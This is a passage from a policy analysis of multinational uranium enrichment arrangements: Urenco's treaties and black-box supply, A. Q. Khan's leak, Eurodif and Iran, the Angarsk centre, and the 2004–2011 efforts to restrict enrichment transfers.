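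Under the treaty, a Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the companies. Its decisions must be unanimous, so any government can block a proposal. Its approval is needed to send the collaboration's information outside the three countries, to license the use of that information there, or to export equipment or materials. The committee also decides questions of secrecy and safeguards, approves the sites of major plants and can give the companies binding orders.

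The three governments promised that nothing from the collaboration would help any non-nuclear-weapon state acquire a bomb. The treaty's definition of such states expressly includes its own parties, so the promise covers West Germany and the Netherlands. The joint companies may not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. After the first ten years, a partner can withdraw on a year's notice, but the promises on peaceful use, safeguards and secrecy stay in force until the partners agree on replacements.

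The veto applies to transfers outside the three countries, and the Joint Committee has no comparable power over how a partner uses centrifuges at home. Governments may also choose not to use the veto. When Urenco resumed shipments of depleted uranium from Gronau to Russia, the committee knew of the plan and did not object, according to der Freitag's *Strahlende Geschäfte*. Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a Green member of the German parliament, argued that the German government could have stopped the shipments with its veto.

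### The treaties with the United States and France

The Almelo treaty allows the partners to make joint agreements with other countries, and in 1992 they signed one with the United States, the Treaty of Washington. Its text, in *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012), provides a framework for a joint venture on American soil using the European process. Construction at Eunice, New Mexico, did not begin until 2006, and enrichment began in June 2010, after an investment of about $5 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco to build new US enrichment plant capacity*.

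France, by contrast, joined because the French nuclear company Areva wanted centrifuges to replace its diffusion enrichment plant, which the European Commission (2004) described as ageing, outdated and expensive to run. In November 2003 Areva and Urenco agreed to share ownership of a centrifuge manufacturer, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). The foreign minister, Philippe Douste-Blazy, told the French parliament that this private deal needed an intergovernmental framework. The four governments signed one, the Treaty of Cardiff, on 12 July 2005.

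The Treaty of Cardiff set up a second committee, with France as its fourth member. France pledged that the plants on its territory would not make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. The later Treaty of Paris also covers ETC and takes account of the plant at Eunice.

### Black-box supply through the Enrichment Technology Company

Urenco and Areva's successor Orano each own half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). Urenco owned the centrifuge technology itself until 2006, when ETC took over the classified know-how for designing and manufacturing the machines. Both companies depend on ETC for their centrifuges, although they compete to sell enrichment.

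This separation makes black-box supply possible. The customer receives finished, sealed centrifuges, already connected in cascades. Its staff learn how to feed in the uranium, control the flow, draw off the product and shut the plant down safely. They do not receive the drawings, rotor composition, bearing details or manufacturing methods, and they may not open the machines. If centrifuges fail, the customer has to go back to the supplier.

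The original partners shared much more, pooling their research and exchanging technical information, and each kept engineers who understood the machines. A country that takes part on those terms could eventually build centrifuges by itself, while a black-box customer can only run the plant it has bought. This restriction helps non-proliferation because inspectors are least likely to find a small, secret second plant.

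Black-box supply does much less to prevent misuse of the plant itself. The pipes connecting the machines are outside the casing, so a host that expelled the supplier's staff could switch the cascades to producing weapons material, as any other operator could. It could also break the seals and study the machines. The supplier could refuse to provide spare parts, but a host rushing to build one or two bombs might not need any.

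Urenco's founders admitted the United States and France by treaty, and both already had nuclear weapons. Keeping the technology closed to them protected commercial secrets and reduced the risk of another leak, but neither country needed Urenco's centrifuges to get a bomb. The black-box plant proposed for Saudi Arabia would be a harder test because Saudi Arabia has no nuclear weapons.

### How A. Q. Khan took the designs

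Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that subcontracted for Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco. Within a week he was visiting UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo to learn how the centrifuges worked, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005). He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and took charge of building a similar plant there.

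A secret Dutch government report of July 1979 concluded that he had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges. Argos (2004), a Dutch investigative radio programme, obtained the report and quoted its finding that he might have seen drawings for the 4M, then the most modern Dutch machine. Until then, people had usually assumed that he took only outdated designs. The version sent to the Dutch parliament did not mention the 4M, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, an archive on the country's nuclear industry.

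Khan is thought to have taken three other centrifuge models, the CNOR, the SNOR and the G-2, according to an analysis by the trade publication *Nuclear Fuel* relayed by the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel. Experts quoted there thought parts of Pakistan's P-1 centrifuge, which smugglers sold to at least Iran and Libya, resembled the 4M. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reports that Dutch ministers later told parliament the technology had apparently reached Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted Khan, but the verdict was overturned.

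Urenco's other owners learned of the leak late. The Joint Committee discussed it in June 1979, three and a half years after Khan had left (Hansard, 1979). In January 1980 the British MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain about security breaches they already knew of. Margaret Thatcher replied that the Dutch government's report examined how far its officials had understood the importance of what Khan was doing, but that Britain had received the report in confidence (Hansard, 1980). By then, according to ministers, the committee had agreed to monitor security more closely, with regular reports from the authorities in all three countries (Hansard, 1979).

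Khan's leak only partly supports the common criticism of multinational staffing. He was a foreigner employed by a Dutch subcontractor, not by Urenco, and a purely Dutch programme could have lost the Dutch designs in the same way. But the G-2 was a German design, and it was within his reach because the partners were exchanging technology. Each partner in such a scheme brings its own contractors and vetting, so a failure by any one of them can expose the others' technology as well as its own.

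Khan took knowledge and no uranium, so his case is consistent with the IAEA experts' view that multinational staffing makes it harder for a host to divert material. It shows that an arrangement that protects well against a host government can still be vulnerable to a thief. Black-box supply addresses this weakness by keeping the know-how in one company, though that company's employees and subcontractors still have to be trustworthy.

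### Britain's request for submarine fuel

On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help restore a national supply of reactor fuel for defence. British submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain stopped producing its own in 1962 and has relied on the United States, which ended all production of highly enriched uranium in 1992.

The request tests how much control the partners have over one another. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) concludes that the treaties could not stop Britain from building a separate military plant. The Almelo treaty forbids the joint companies to make weapons-grade uranium for weapons, but this ban does not cover submarine fuel. The treaty also bars the partners from enriching uranium outside the consortium, but only commercially,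 so a military plant would be allowed. Its ban on helping states acquire the bomb does not apply to Britain, which already has it.

A more practical way for the other governments to block the plant is to stop ETC from supplying the centrifuges. The Netherlands, Germany and France could each instruct their representatives in ETC's ownership structure to vote against the sale. The panel points out that such a vote would formally be an internal company matter, so the public might never learn how a government had voted or why.

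The Dutch government has already accepted the request. The foreign minister, Berendsen (2026), told parliament in *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* that when Urenco was founded, Britain had reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence, and that Urenco was obliged to cooperate. The panel could not establish whether anyone wrote this reservation down at the time.

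Germany's position was less clear in August 2026. According to taz's *Schleichende Militarisierung von Urenco*, the government said Britain did not plan to use uranium enriched in Germany, but did not say whether Urenco's research arm at Gronau would contribute. Mareike Hermeier, a member of parliament for the Left party, argued that the unanimity rule in the Almelo treaty gave Germany a veto.

Her claim looks doubtful on the treaty's wording, because the unanimity rule covers transfers outside the three countries and Capenhurst is in one of them. Article IV may support her claim better. It says that a partner may use information it receives under the treaty only for the purposes of the collaboration, "except as may otherwise be agreed". If Britain obtained a reservation in 1970, that exception would probably cover it. If it did not, Germany and the Netherlands have a stronger case that they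 should be asked.

The German government may soon have a more direct say in Urenco. Late in 2026, €4 billion for buying shares in energy companies was unexpectedly added to the draft federal budget. Bauchmüller, Hulverscheidt and Ismar, in *Bund plant Milliardeneinstieg bei Atomkonzern Urenco*, reported that the money was for a stake in Urenco. According to the news agency report *Bund plant Milliarden-Beteiligung am Atomkonzern Urenco*, the state would take over the whole third that RWE and E.ON hold, but the ministries declined to comment. Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan*, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, adds that Britain had asked Berlin to step in and that there had been American interest in the shares.

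### Capacity and expansion

Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025* gives a total capacity of 17.2 million SWU a year, enough for about 160 large reactors. Capacity was 17.3 million SWU a year earlier, so the new cascades that started in 2025 did not fully make up for losses elsewhere. The company had projects under way to add 2.5 million SWU at three sites. In June 2026 it announced another plant at Eunice, which raised the planned additions to 4.6 million SWU by 2036, according to Urenco's *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026). Its order book grew from €21.3 billion to €27.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

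Capacity figures for individual plants vary. World Nuclear News puts Eunice at about 4.3 million SWU a year, while the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Urenco USA is halfway through its planned expansion* (2026) estimates 4.65 million. The figures below for Almelo and Gronau come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026), and the Capenhurst figure is the company's total minus the capacity of the other plants.

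| Plant | Capacity, SWU a year | Planned additions |
|---|---|---|
| Almelo, Netherlands | 5.1 million | 1.5 million, with the second half due from 2030 |
| Eunice, United States | 4.3 to 4.65 million | 0.7 million by 2027, then about 2.1 million by 2036 |
| Capenhurst, Britain | About 4 million | A separate plant for fuel enriched to just under 20% |
| Gronau, Germany | 3.4 to 3.6 million | Probably about 0.3 million |

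The new plant at Capenhurst is meant for reactor designs that need more highly enriched fuel than today's reactors use. Urenco expects to offer enrichment up to 19.75% there from 2031, and the plant could initially produce up to 27 tonnes a year. Uranium enriched to 19.75% still counts as low-enriched, but nine tenths of the work needed to enrich it to 90% has already been done.

### Whether Urenco limited latency

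Urenco did not limit latency at all, if latency is measured by what the partners could do. Gronau has the capacity to produce more than 600 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium a year, and Almelo about 950. Starting from 4% enriched fuel, Gronau could enrich one significant quantity in about five hours, not counting the time to re-pipe the cascades. Germany also has a branch of ETC at Jülich and Urenco's main technology teams at Gronau, and few other states without nuclear weapons are as well equipped to make the material for one.

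The case for Urenco has to rest on how these plants are governed. A German government that wanted to misuse Gronau would be breaking a treaty with two neighbours as well as the NPT, in a plant owned by a company the three countries jointly control. It would lose its centrifuge supplier. Its partners would probably hear of unusual orders early and would have a direct interest in objecting. None of this would physically stop Germany from seizing the plant, and the Joint Committee's veto would be of little use afterwards. The partners could still penalise Germany for misuse and give other governments some warning.

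Joint ownership has also meant that German enrichment causes little controversy abroad. Germany has shut all its power reactors, so it no longer needs Gronau for its own fuel, and a purely national plant would now be hard to explain to other governments. Gronau serves foreign customers as part of Urenco, and Urenco Deutschland is licensed indefinitely to produce up to 4.5 million SWU a year. In 2019 the German parliament rejected a proposal from the Greens and the Left to close the plant.

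How far Urenco limited West Germany's latent capability depends on what the country would have done without it. It seems more likely that West Germany would have built a national plant, since it was already developing centrifuges, and in that case the treaty put the same capability under foreign supervision. But it might have kept buying enrichment from the United States, in which case the treaty helped it acquire a capability it would otherwise have lacked.

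The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from that of NATO. All three partners are members and have had American protection throughout, which gave West Germany and the Netherlands a strong reason not to want a bomb. Urenco has never had to restrain a partner that wanted one. In late 2026 the Christian Democrat politician Roderich Kiesewetter welcomed the German state's planned purchase partly because, he said, Germany could not rely on the American nuclear umbrella for ever. In *Kiesewetter begrüßt geplanten Urenco-Einstieg des Bundes*, he speaks of a future European security structure, not of a German bomb. If confidence in the alliance failed, though, Germany would already have the plant and the engineers.

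Urenco may have done more to limit latency among its customers than among its owners. It supplies more than 50 customers in over 20 countries, and most countries that can buy enrichment reliably have little commercial reason to build a plant, though here too nobody knows which of them would have built one. Customers outside the three countries have weaker guarantees than the partners, who can insist on having their orders filled, because a treaty lets each of the three governments veto exports. A government worried about political cut-offs could reasonably prefer to be an owner, but new partners would need the founders' unanimous consent, and full partnership would give them access to the technology that the founders now keep closed.

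## Eurodif and Angarsk: shares in a plant without its technology

A country can own part of an enrichment plant without learning how the machines work. The partners pay for shares and a claim on the enriched uranium, while the host country runs the plant and keeps the technology. France set up Eurodif this way in the 1970s, and Russia did the same with the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk in 2007. Unlike Urenco's founders, the partners gain no ability to enrich uranium themselves, but they depend on the host for what they have paid for. Iran's stake in Eurodif and Ukraine's in the Angarsk centre both ended up bringing their owners no uranium.

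### How Eurodif divided the shares

France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden founded Eurodif in 1973 to build a gaseous diffusion plant at Tricastin in southern France. Sweden withdrew in 1974, and Iran took over its 10% share in 1975, although Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* lists Iran as a founder.

Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, a joint company with France, which owned 25% of Eurodif. This gave Iran a 10% interest in Eurodif. FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a 1977 report for the US government that lists the other holdings as 28% held directly by France, 25% by Italy and 11% each by Belgium and Spain. France also owned the remaining 60% of Sofidif. If that let it direct Sofidif's vote, France controlled 53% of the votes in Eurodif with an economic interest of 43%.

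The partners agreed to buy all their enrichment from Eurodif and took no part in running the plant, which operated solely under French law. By the mid-2000s it was supplying 8 million SWU and exporting to almost 100 reactors. A tenth of that output would fuel seven or eight large reactors, so Iran's claim on it was potentially valuable.

### Iran's loan and the settlement of 1991

The shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, was planning a large nuclear power programme. In 1974 he lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission to build the Eurodif plant, and the loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the enriched uranium. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment. That October it ordered two French reactors for $2 billion, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*.

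The programme collapsed with the 1979 revolution. Ayatollah Khomeini had no interest in nuclear power at first, and the new government cancelled the Eurodif agreement and stopped its payments. The reactor order ended in April, and the components went into two reactors at Gravelines in northern France. Eurodif began operating the same year but never delivered fuel to Iran.

Iran then claimed its $1 billion back with interest, and the French companies claimed compensation for what Iran had cancelled. The companies tried to recover it by attaching the loan repayments, which means having a court hold the money against their claims. A law report of the case, *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021), treats Iran as having repudiated the agreements.

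In late 1986 France and Iran agreed to take the Eurodif loan to international arbitration, and France made a first repayment of $330 million, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute*. MEES's *France Hints at Second Repayment of Eurodif Loan* (1987) reports that in December 1987 a French spokesman hinted at a second instalment, shortly after the two countries had apparently agreed to release each other's embassy staff. The timing suggests that Iran's chances of getting its money back depended partly on its relations with France.

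By 1991 Iran wanted the uranium after all. Its foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, went to Paris that July to complete an agreement on the loan. The Los Angeles Times article *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* cited French newspaper reports that a late Iranian request for enriched uranium had kept his French counterpart from signing, and that France had refused the request.

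The two sides settled at the end of the year, and Iran got no uranium. It received $1.6 billion in total for the loan and interest, and an export insurer covered part of the French firms' losses. American consumer prices had risen about 2.8-fold since 1974, so Iran got back less in real terms than it had lent, even allowing for the earlier instalments.

Iran remained a shareholder, but under the 1991 agreements Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium (French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2007). The shares still offered only a dividend, which France blocked in 2007 after a UN Security Council resolution froze the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

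### Who broke the bargain

In the Iranian account, Iran lent money for the plant, paid in advance for enrichment and still owned a share, but France refused to hand over the uranium. Tehran takes this as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable, and later used it to justify enriching at home. In the French account, Iran broke the agreement in 1979 by cancelling its orders and withholding payment, and the contract expired in 1990, so France had no obligation to deliver when Iran changed its mind. Western governments had also imposed sanctions on Iran by then.

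The French account of the uranium dispute fits the order of events better. Iran cancelled before Eurodif had delivered anything, and in 1991 it had no working power reactor in which to use the fuel. Iran has a stronger complaint about the money. A customer that cancels an order doesn't normally forfeit a loan to the supplier, and Iran waited twelve years for the last of the repayment. The delay also helped France on the uranium, because the contract ran out before the dispute was settled.

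Even a government that accepts the French account has reason to be wary of such a share. France held the plant, the uranium and the borrowed money, so Iran could get none of them back without France's agreement. The newspapers said in 1991 that Iran had no obvious civilian need for the uranium. That may have been a good reason to refuse, but it is a judgement about Iran's motives, and a shareholder cannot stop the host country from making such a judgement.

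Eurodif did supply its other partners with fuel. Belgium, Italy and Spain never built commercial enrichment plants of their own, though they might not have built any without Eurodif either.

### What a share in the Angarsk centre buys

Russia's centre also began with an offer to Iran. In November 2005 Russia proposed joint ownership of an enrichment venture on Russian soil, which Iran dismissed. Two months later Vladimir Putin widened the offer into a plan for a network of centres open to any interested country, according to Loukianova's *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*. Russia and Kazakhstan founded the first centre through an agreement in May 2007, and other countries could join it by signing a similar agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *International enrichment centre agreement signed* (2007).

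Angarsk was chosen because its enrichment plant is the only one of Russia's four outside a closed city and has never had a military role. World Nuclear Association's *Russia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026) gives the plant's capacity as 2.6 million SWU a year, enough for about 25 large reactors.

The foreign members own no part of this plant. Their shares are in a separate company under Russian law, which at first had no enrichment capacity and had to place orders with the plant, as PIR Center's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre in Angarsk and International Assurances of Supply* (2022) explains. In 2008 Russia had no plans to install extra centrifuges for the company. The low share price reflects that members are paying for access to Russian enrichment and hardly investing in it. Armenia paid 2.6 million roubles, or $77,530, for 10%, according to World Nuclear News' *Ukraine contract for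 international enrichment centre*. At that price the whole company was worth less than $800,000, whereas Urenco's plant at Eunice cost about $5 billion.

Russia started with 90% of the shares and Kazakhstan with 10%. Ukraine bought 10% in October 2010, also for 2.6 million roubles, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2010). Armenia's purchase by 2012 reduced Russia's share to 70%. Russia planned from the start to keep at least 51%, so the other members could not outvote it by their shares alone.

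All three have guaranteed access to enrichment, a seat on the board and a right to dividends, but no access to the technology. Ukraine also expected its share to bring a better price. Kazakhstan, as co-founder, has a say in who joins, and it approved Ukraine's membership in January 2010, eleven months after Russia did.

Accounts differ on whether members must give up enrichment at home. Loukianova reports that the centre's charter requires it, and that Kazakhstan accepted the condition despite early doubts that it would. IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre* says the centre aims to provide access without restricting national fuel-cycle programmes. In a 2007 statement to the IAEA, Russia took a position between the two, describing the centre as meant "chiefly" for states not developing enrichment on their territory. Russia may have applied the condition more firmly with its neighbours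 than in its public offer. If the condition does bind members, it is stricter than what the fuel reserve on the same site requires of its buyers.

Few states wanted to join on these terms. By November 2008 Russia had approached Japan, South Korea, South Africa, Finland and several others. Uzbekistan turned the offer down, saying it had its own view of the matter. Russia also offered a stake to India, but then excluded it by making NPT membership a condition. No country has joined since Armenia, and every foreign member is a former Soviet republic that already had close nuclear ties with Russia.

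### How much the members have used it

Ukraine signed a supply contract with the centre and expected the first enriched uranium before the end of 2012. It would send natural uranium to be enriched, and the Russian company TVEL would then make it into fuel assemblies. TVEL already supplied most of Ukraine's fuel and included the enrichment in the price. The contract therefore let Ukraine buy enrichment separately but left it dependent on Russia for both enrichment and fuel assemblies.

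The quantities were small. Ten years after Putin's announcement, a customer said at a press conference that it had bought 60,000 SWU a year, according to Rosatom's *The press conference 10 years of the initiative*. That is about half of what a large reactor needs for one refuelling, and about 2% of the Angarsk plant's capacity. The customer was probably Ukraine, given its contract. If so, the centre was meeting about a twentieth of the needs of a country with fifteen power reactors.

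Purchases by the other two are harder to establish. Armenia has one operating reactor. Kazakhstan has none, and its state company Kazatomprom got enrichment for its customers through a different joint venture with Russia, the similarly named Uranium Enrichment Centre. Kazatomprom owned half of that company until 2020, when it sold all but one share to TVEL for €90 million. It kept the single share to preserve its contractual right to enrichment, according to the World Nuclear Association. The sale shows that the size of a shareholding can matter little when a contract gives the holder access to enrichment. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020) confirms that Kazatomprom remained a member of the separate Angarsk centre.

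### Ukraine's membership after 2014 and 2022

Ukraine stayed in the centre after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Rosatom's *LEU bank in Kazakhstan approved* (2015) still listed it as a member. If Ukraine was the customer at the press conference, it was also completing a new contract for 2016 while Russian-backed forces held part of its territory. Neither government seems to have thought the centre worth a dispute, perhaps because Ukraine relied so heavily on Russian fuel anyway.

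Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 ended the cooperation. Ukrinform's *Ukraine terminates cooperation with Russia in nuclear power sector* reported that Ukraine terminated its 1993 nuclear power agreement with Russia that August. On 5 February 2023 Ukraine imposed sanctions on the centre, which run until 2073 according to BlackSeaNews' *AO Mezhdunarodnyy Tsentr po Obogashcheniyu Urana (International Uranium Enrichment Centre JSC)*.

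Ukraine is still formally a member, and in October 2026 the centre listed it as a participant alongside Russia, Kazakhstan and Armenia. The sanctions may make it difficult to leave. The official list, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Додаток до рішення Ради національної безпеки і оборони України* (2023), bans all trade with Rosatom and all dealings in securities issued by sanctioned companies. If the same measures cover the centre, Ukraine has barred its state company from selling the shares.

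Ukraine replaced the enrichment by buying it from Urenco. In November 2023 its nuclear operator signed a contract that runs to 2035 and can be extended to 2043 (Energoatom, 2023). Britain later guaranteed a £210 million loan to pay for two years of deliveries, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine's *United Kingdom provides GBP 210 million guarantee* (2026). Ukraine lost far less than Iran had, because its share had cost little and other suppliers could take over. But its stake at Angarsk did not secure its fuel supply once Russia had become an enemy.

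### Comparison with sharing the technology

Unlike Urenco's founders, who learned to design and build centrifuges, partners in Eurodif and the Angarsk centre learn almost nothing that would help them enrich by themselves. Iran is a useful test because it held shares in Eurodif for decades and had a strong interest in the technology. Its centrifuge programme drew instead on A. Q. Khan's network, whose designs came partly from the Urenco partners. Withholding the technology seems to have worked at Eurodif's Tricastin plant, but it could not stop Iran from getting a different technology elsewhere.

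This secrecy also disadvantages honest partners. Arms Control Today points out that Eurodif's other shareholders lacked the information to judge decisions such as whether to invest in new technology. They would also have found it hard to tell a real technical fault from an excuse for late delivery.

The partners can also be denied much more than Urenco's founders, which have plants at home and a treaty backing their orders. A partner without a plant can lose its deliveries, its dividends and, as Iran did for years, the money it has invested. At Angarsk it could also lose any natural uranium it had sent for enrichment. Russia drafted legal changes to recognise foreign ownership of nuclear material on its soil, but ownership would be of little use to a country that could not get the material out.

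Only the host country can seize the plant. France and Russia already have nuclear weapons, so they would gain no new capability by seizing one. This is the main non-proliferation advantage over Urenco, because Germany or the Netherlands would gain a new capability, as would any other host without nuclear weapons. The safest hosts are therefore the few nuclear-armed states, but a partner that falls out with one of them has little means of making it deliver.

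## The 2004 US proposal to limit enrichment to existing holders

In February 2004 President George W. Bush asked the world's main nuclear exporters to stop selling enrichment technology to countries that did not already have a working plant. Those countries would buy fuel instead, with assured access if they renounced enrichment. France had already withheld the technology from its foreign partners in Eurodif. The exporters never agreed to Bush's proposal, and after seven years of negotiation they instead adopted a list of conditions that a country without a plant can meet.

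### The Khan network and the speech of 11 February

Bush spoke a week after A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. Bush (2004) described the operation of Khan's network in *Remarks at the National Defense University*. It supplied centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia made parts, and Khan's deputy shipped them through Dubai, using a computer company as a front. American and British intelligence followed one consignment to Dubai and onto a German-owned ship bound for Libya. German and Italian authorities stopped the ship and found centrifuge parts in containers declared as used machinery. Libya then agreed to give up its nuclear weapons programme.

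The fourth of Bush's seven proposals concerned lawful enrichment and reprocessing plants, while most of the others dealt with smuggling, weapons materials and the running of the IAEA. He argued that the NPT had a loophole that let members produce bomb material under the cover of a civil programme, and said North Korea and Iran had used it. He asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting governments agree common rules for nuclear sales, to "refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment and technologies" to any state that did not "already possess full-scale, functioning enrichment and reprocessing plants".

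In return, exporters were to ensure "reliable access at reasonable cost to fuel for civilian reactors" for states that renounced both technologies. Bush did not say who would hold the fuel or what would happen if a supplier government broke off trade. His fifth proposal would have allowed only states that had signed an Additional Protocol to import civil nuclear equipment from 2005. The United States had signed one, but the Senate had not yet approved it.

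The limit on sales would have done little to stop Khan, whose customers bought from smugglers and whose own country was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It was better suited to stopping a government that acquires a plant openly, follows the rules for years and then uses it to make material for weapons.

### Which states the line put inside and outside

Bush's wording left it unclear who qualified. Read literally, it required a state to have both enrichment and reprocessing plants. This would have excluded Germany and the Netherlands, two of the leading suppliers, which had large enrichment plants through Urenco but no full-scale reprocessing. India and Pakistan had working plants but had never joined the NPT. In April 2004, US ambassador Jackie Sanders narrowed the exemption to NPT members in full compliance with the treaty, according to USINFO (2004), a US government news service. That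 excluded India and Pakistan, as well as Iran, whose undeclared enrichment work the IAEA was then investigating.

On the most natural reading, the existing holders were the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Brazil and Argentina were borderline cases, since Brazil was still finishing a centrifuge plant at Resende and Argentina's small plant had been idle for years. The non-holders included several countries with better commercial reasons than most to want a plant: Canada, Australia and Kazakhstan, which mined much of the world's uranium; South Korea, which had a large fleet of reactors; and South Africa, which had closed the enrichment plants that served its former weapons programme.

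The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, objected at the time in *The Bush Proposals to Curb Nuclear Proliferation* that it was "by no means clear" which states would have to accept the restrictions, and that Bush had done nothing to make them less discriminatory. The group also disputed his claim that peaceful nuclear energy does not require enrichment. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, and the group thought the real task was to arrange long-term multilateral supplies that would make national plants unnecessary. Other critics told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that Bush's plan would undercut a more promising IAEA proposal to put fuel plants under international ownership. The IAEA proposal would allow newcomers to own a share of the plants instead of only buying fuel, as they would under Bush's plan.

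### The G8's yearly moratoria

The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus, so a single member could block the limit. Gary Samore, an American non-proliferation specialist, told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that he doubted it would pass, because Brazil and South Korea, both members, had shown interest in enrichment. The first attempt failed. According to NTI, the group's plenary meeting in May 2004 considered conditions of supply but did not go as far as Bush had proposed. Six members, including Russia, Argentina and Brazil, had not completed an Additional Protocol themselves.

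The United States had more success with the G8, the group of seven large Western economies and Russia. At Sea Island in June 2004, the G8 leaders agreed on a one-year pause. The *G-8 Action Plan on Nonproliferation* said it would be "prudent not to inaugurate new initiatives" that transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to additional states. The leaders expected to have permanent rules by the next summit. They also promised to work on reliable access to fuel for all states that kept their non-proliferation commitments. Within four months of Bush's proposal, they had dropped its condition that states renounce enrichment in exchange for that access.

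The United States hoped to make the pause permanent, according to Reaching Critical Will (2004), a disarmament group that follows UN meetings. The G8 leaders instead extended it a year at a time, first at Gleneagles in 2005, where they again called it "prudent", and then in 2006 and 2007. The G8 Research Group judged in its *Final Compliance Report* (2005) that every member except Russia had kept the promise in the first year. Russia is not known to have sold an enrichment plant to a new state in that time.

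In 2008 the United States and Canada negotiated a replacement for the pause. The U.S. State Department's *G8 NPDG Considers Nonproliferation Statement* (2008), a leaked cable, describes a draft that would let G8 members sell plants to additional states on conditions that "do not permit or enable replication of the facilities". Urenco's owners already used this arrangement, known as black-box supply. The European Union's representative worried that even this draft might conflict with Euratom's rules, which surprised colleagues who remembered that the G8 had accepted stricter limits before. The leaders' declaration that July, G8 (2008), welcomed the suppliers' progress towards "a criteria based approach".

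By then the Bush administration had given up on a ban. John Wolf, a senior State Department non-proliferation official until 2004, objected that too many people were already enriching and reprocessing nuclear fuel.

In the *L'Aquila Statement on Non-Proliferation* of 2009, G8 members agreed to apply the Nuclear Suppliers Group's unfinished draft of November 2008 as national policy for a year, and they renewed the commitment in 2010. The Hindu reported the renewal as a ban on sales to countries that had not signed the NPT, such as India, and it did have that effect for India. But the policy no longer excluded NPT members solely because they lacked a plant.

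### The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership

The administration tried a second approach in February 2006, when Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman launched the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership (GNEP). Under the plan, countries with full fuel cycles would supply fuel and take back the spent fuel, and their customers would agree not to enrich or reprocess.

According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Failure of GNEP strategy* (2008), this plan was weak because uranium producers such as Canada and Australia had no obvious reason to promise to sell only raw uranium and never the more valuable enriched product. The partnership's Statement of Principles, which the United States and fifteen other countries signed in September 2007, contained no commitment to limit enrichment and made clear that partners "would not give up any rights". Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Ukraine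 were among those that had pressed for this language. By April 2008, according to the panel, Canada had apparently secured an arrangement that would let it build an enrichment plant.

The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* calls the statement a shift in US policy. The statement made it easier to join the partnership, which had 25 members by November 2008, but members accepted no restriction on enrichment by joining.

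GNEP also weakened the American argument because it included plans for a large reprocessing plant in the United States, which had discouraged reprocessing abroad since the 1970s. This made it harder to tell South Korea that it did not need the technology. Congress was sceptical because of both cost and proliferation. It gave the programme $179 million of the $395 million requested for 2008 and barred spending on construction. The Obama administration halted the domestic plants and turned the partnership into a forum, the International Framework for Nuclear Energy Cooperation.

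### The supplier guidelines of 2011

Until 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule for these technologies was simply that members should "exercise restraint" in transferring them (Nuclear Suppliers Group 2008). In June 2011 the group, by then 46 governments, agreed on a more specific rule at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. The White House (2011) welcomed the decision, though it was not the one Bush had asked for.

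The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013) reproduces the guidelines. Suppliers should not authorise a transfer of enrichment or reprocessing plants, equipment or technology unless the recipient:

- belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it;
- has no serious safeguards breach before the IAEA's Board, and is not under Board demands to take further steps;
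- follows the group's guidelines and has reported to the UN Security Council that its export controls are effective;
- has an agreement with the supplier government covering non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and re-export;
- has promised the supplier to protect the plant physically to an agreed standard;
- has committed itself to the IAEA's safety standards and follows the accepted safety conventions.

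The recipient should also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, with an exception for regional arrangements. Any state that meets the criteria is eligible for enrichment technology, even if it has never had a plant.

The guidelines then restrict what an eligible state can buy. Suppliers should seek a legally binding promise that the plant will not enrich beyond 20%, and design it to prevent this as far as practicable. For established technology such as centrifuges, they should avoid sharing design and manufacturing knowledge, and supply the plant on terms that prevent the buyer from copying it. Partners in a joint enterprise may still share technology among themselves, which protects arrangements like Urenco's. The group also asks suppliers to encourage foreign or multinational participation as an alternative to purely national plants.

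These terms keep much of what Bush wanted, since buying a sealed plant does not bring a newcomer much closer to building a secret one. But a buyer that honours the 20% limit can still stockpile uranium that has already undergone most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade.

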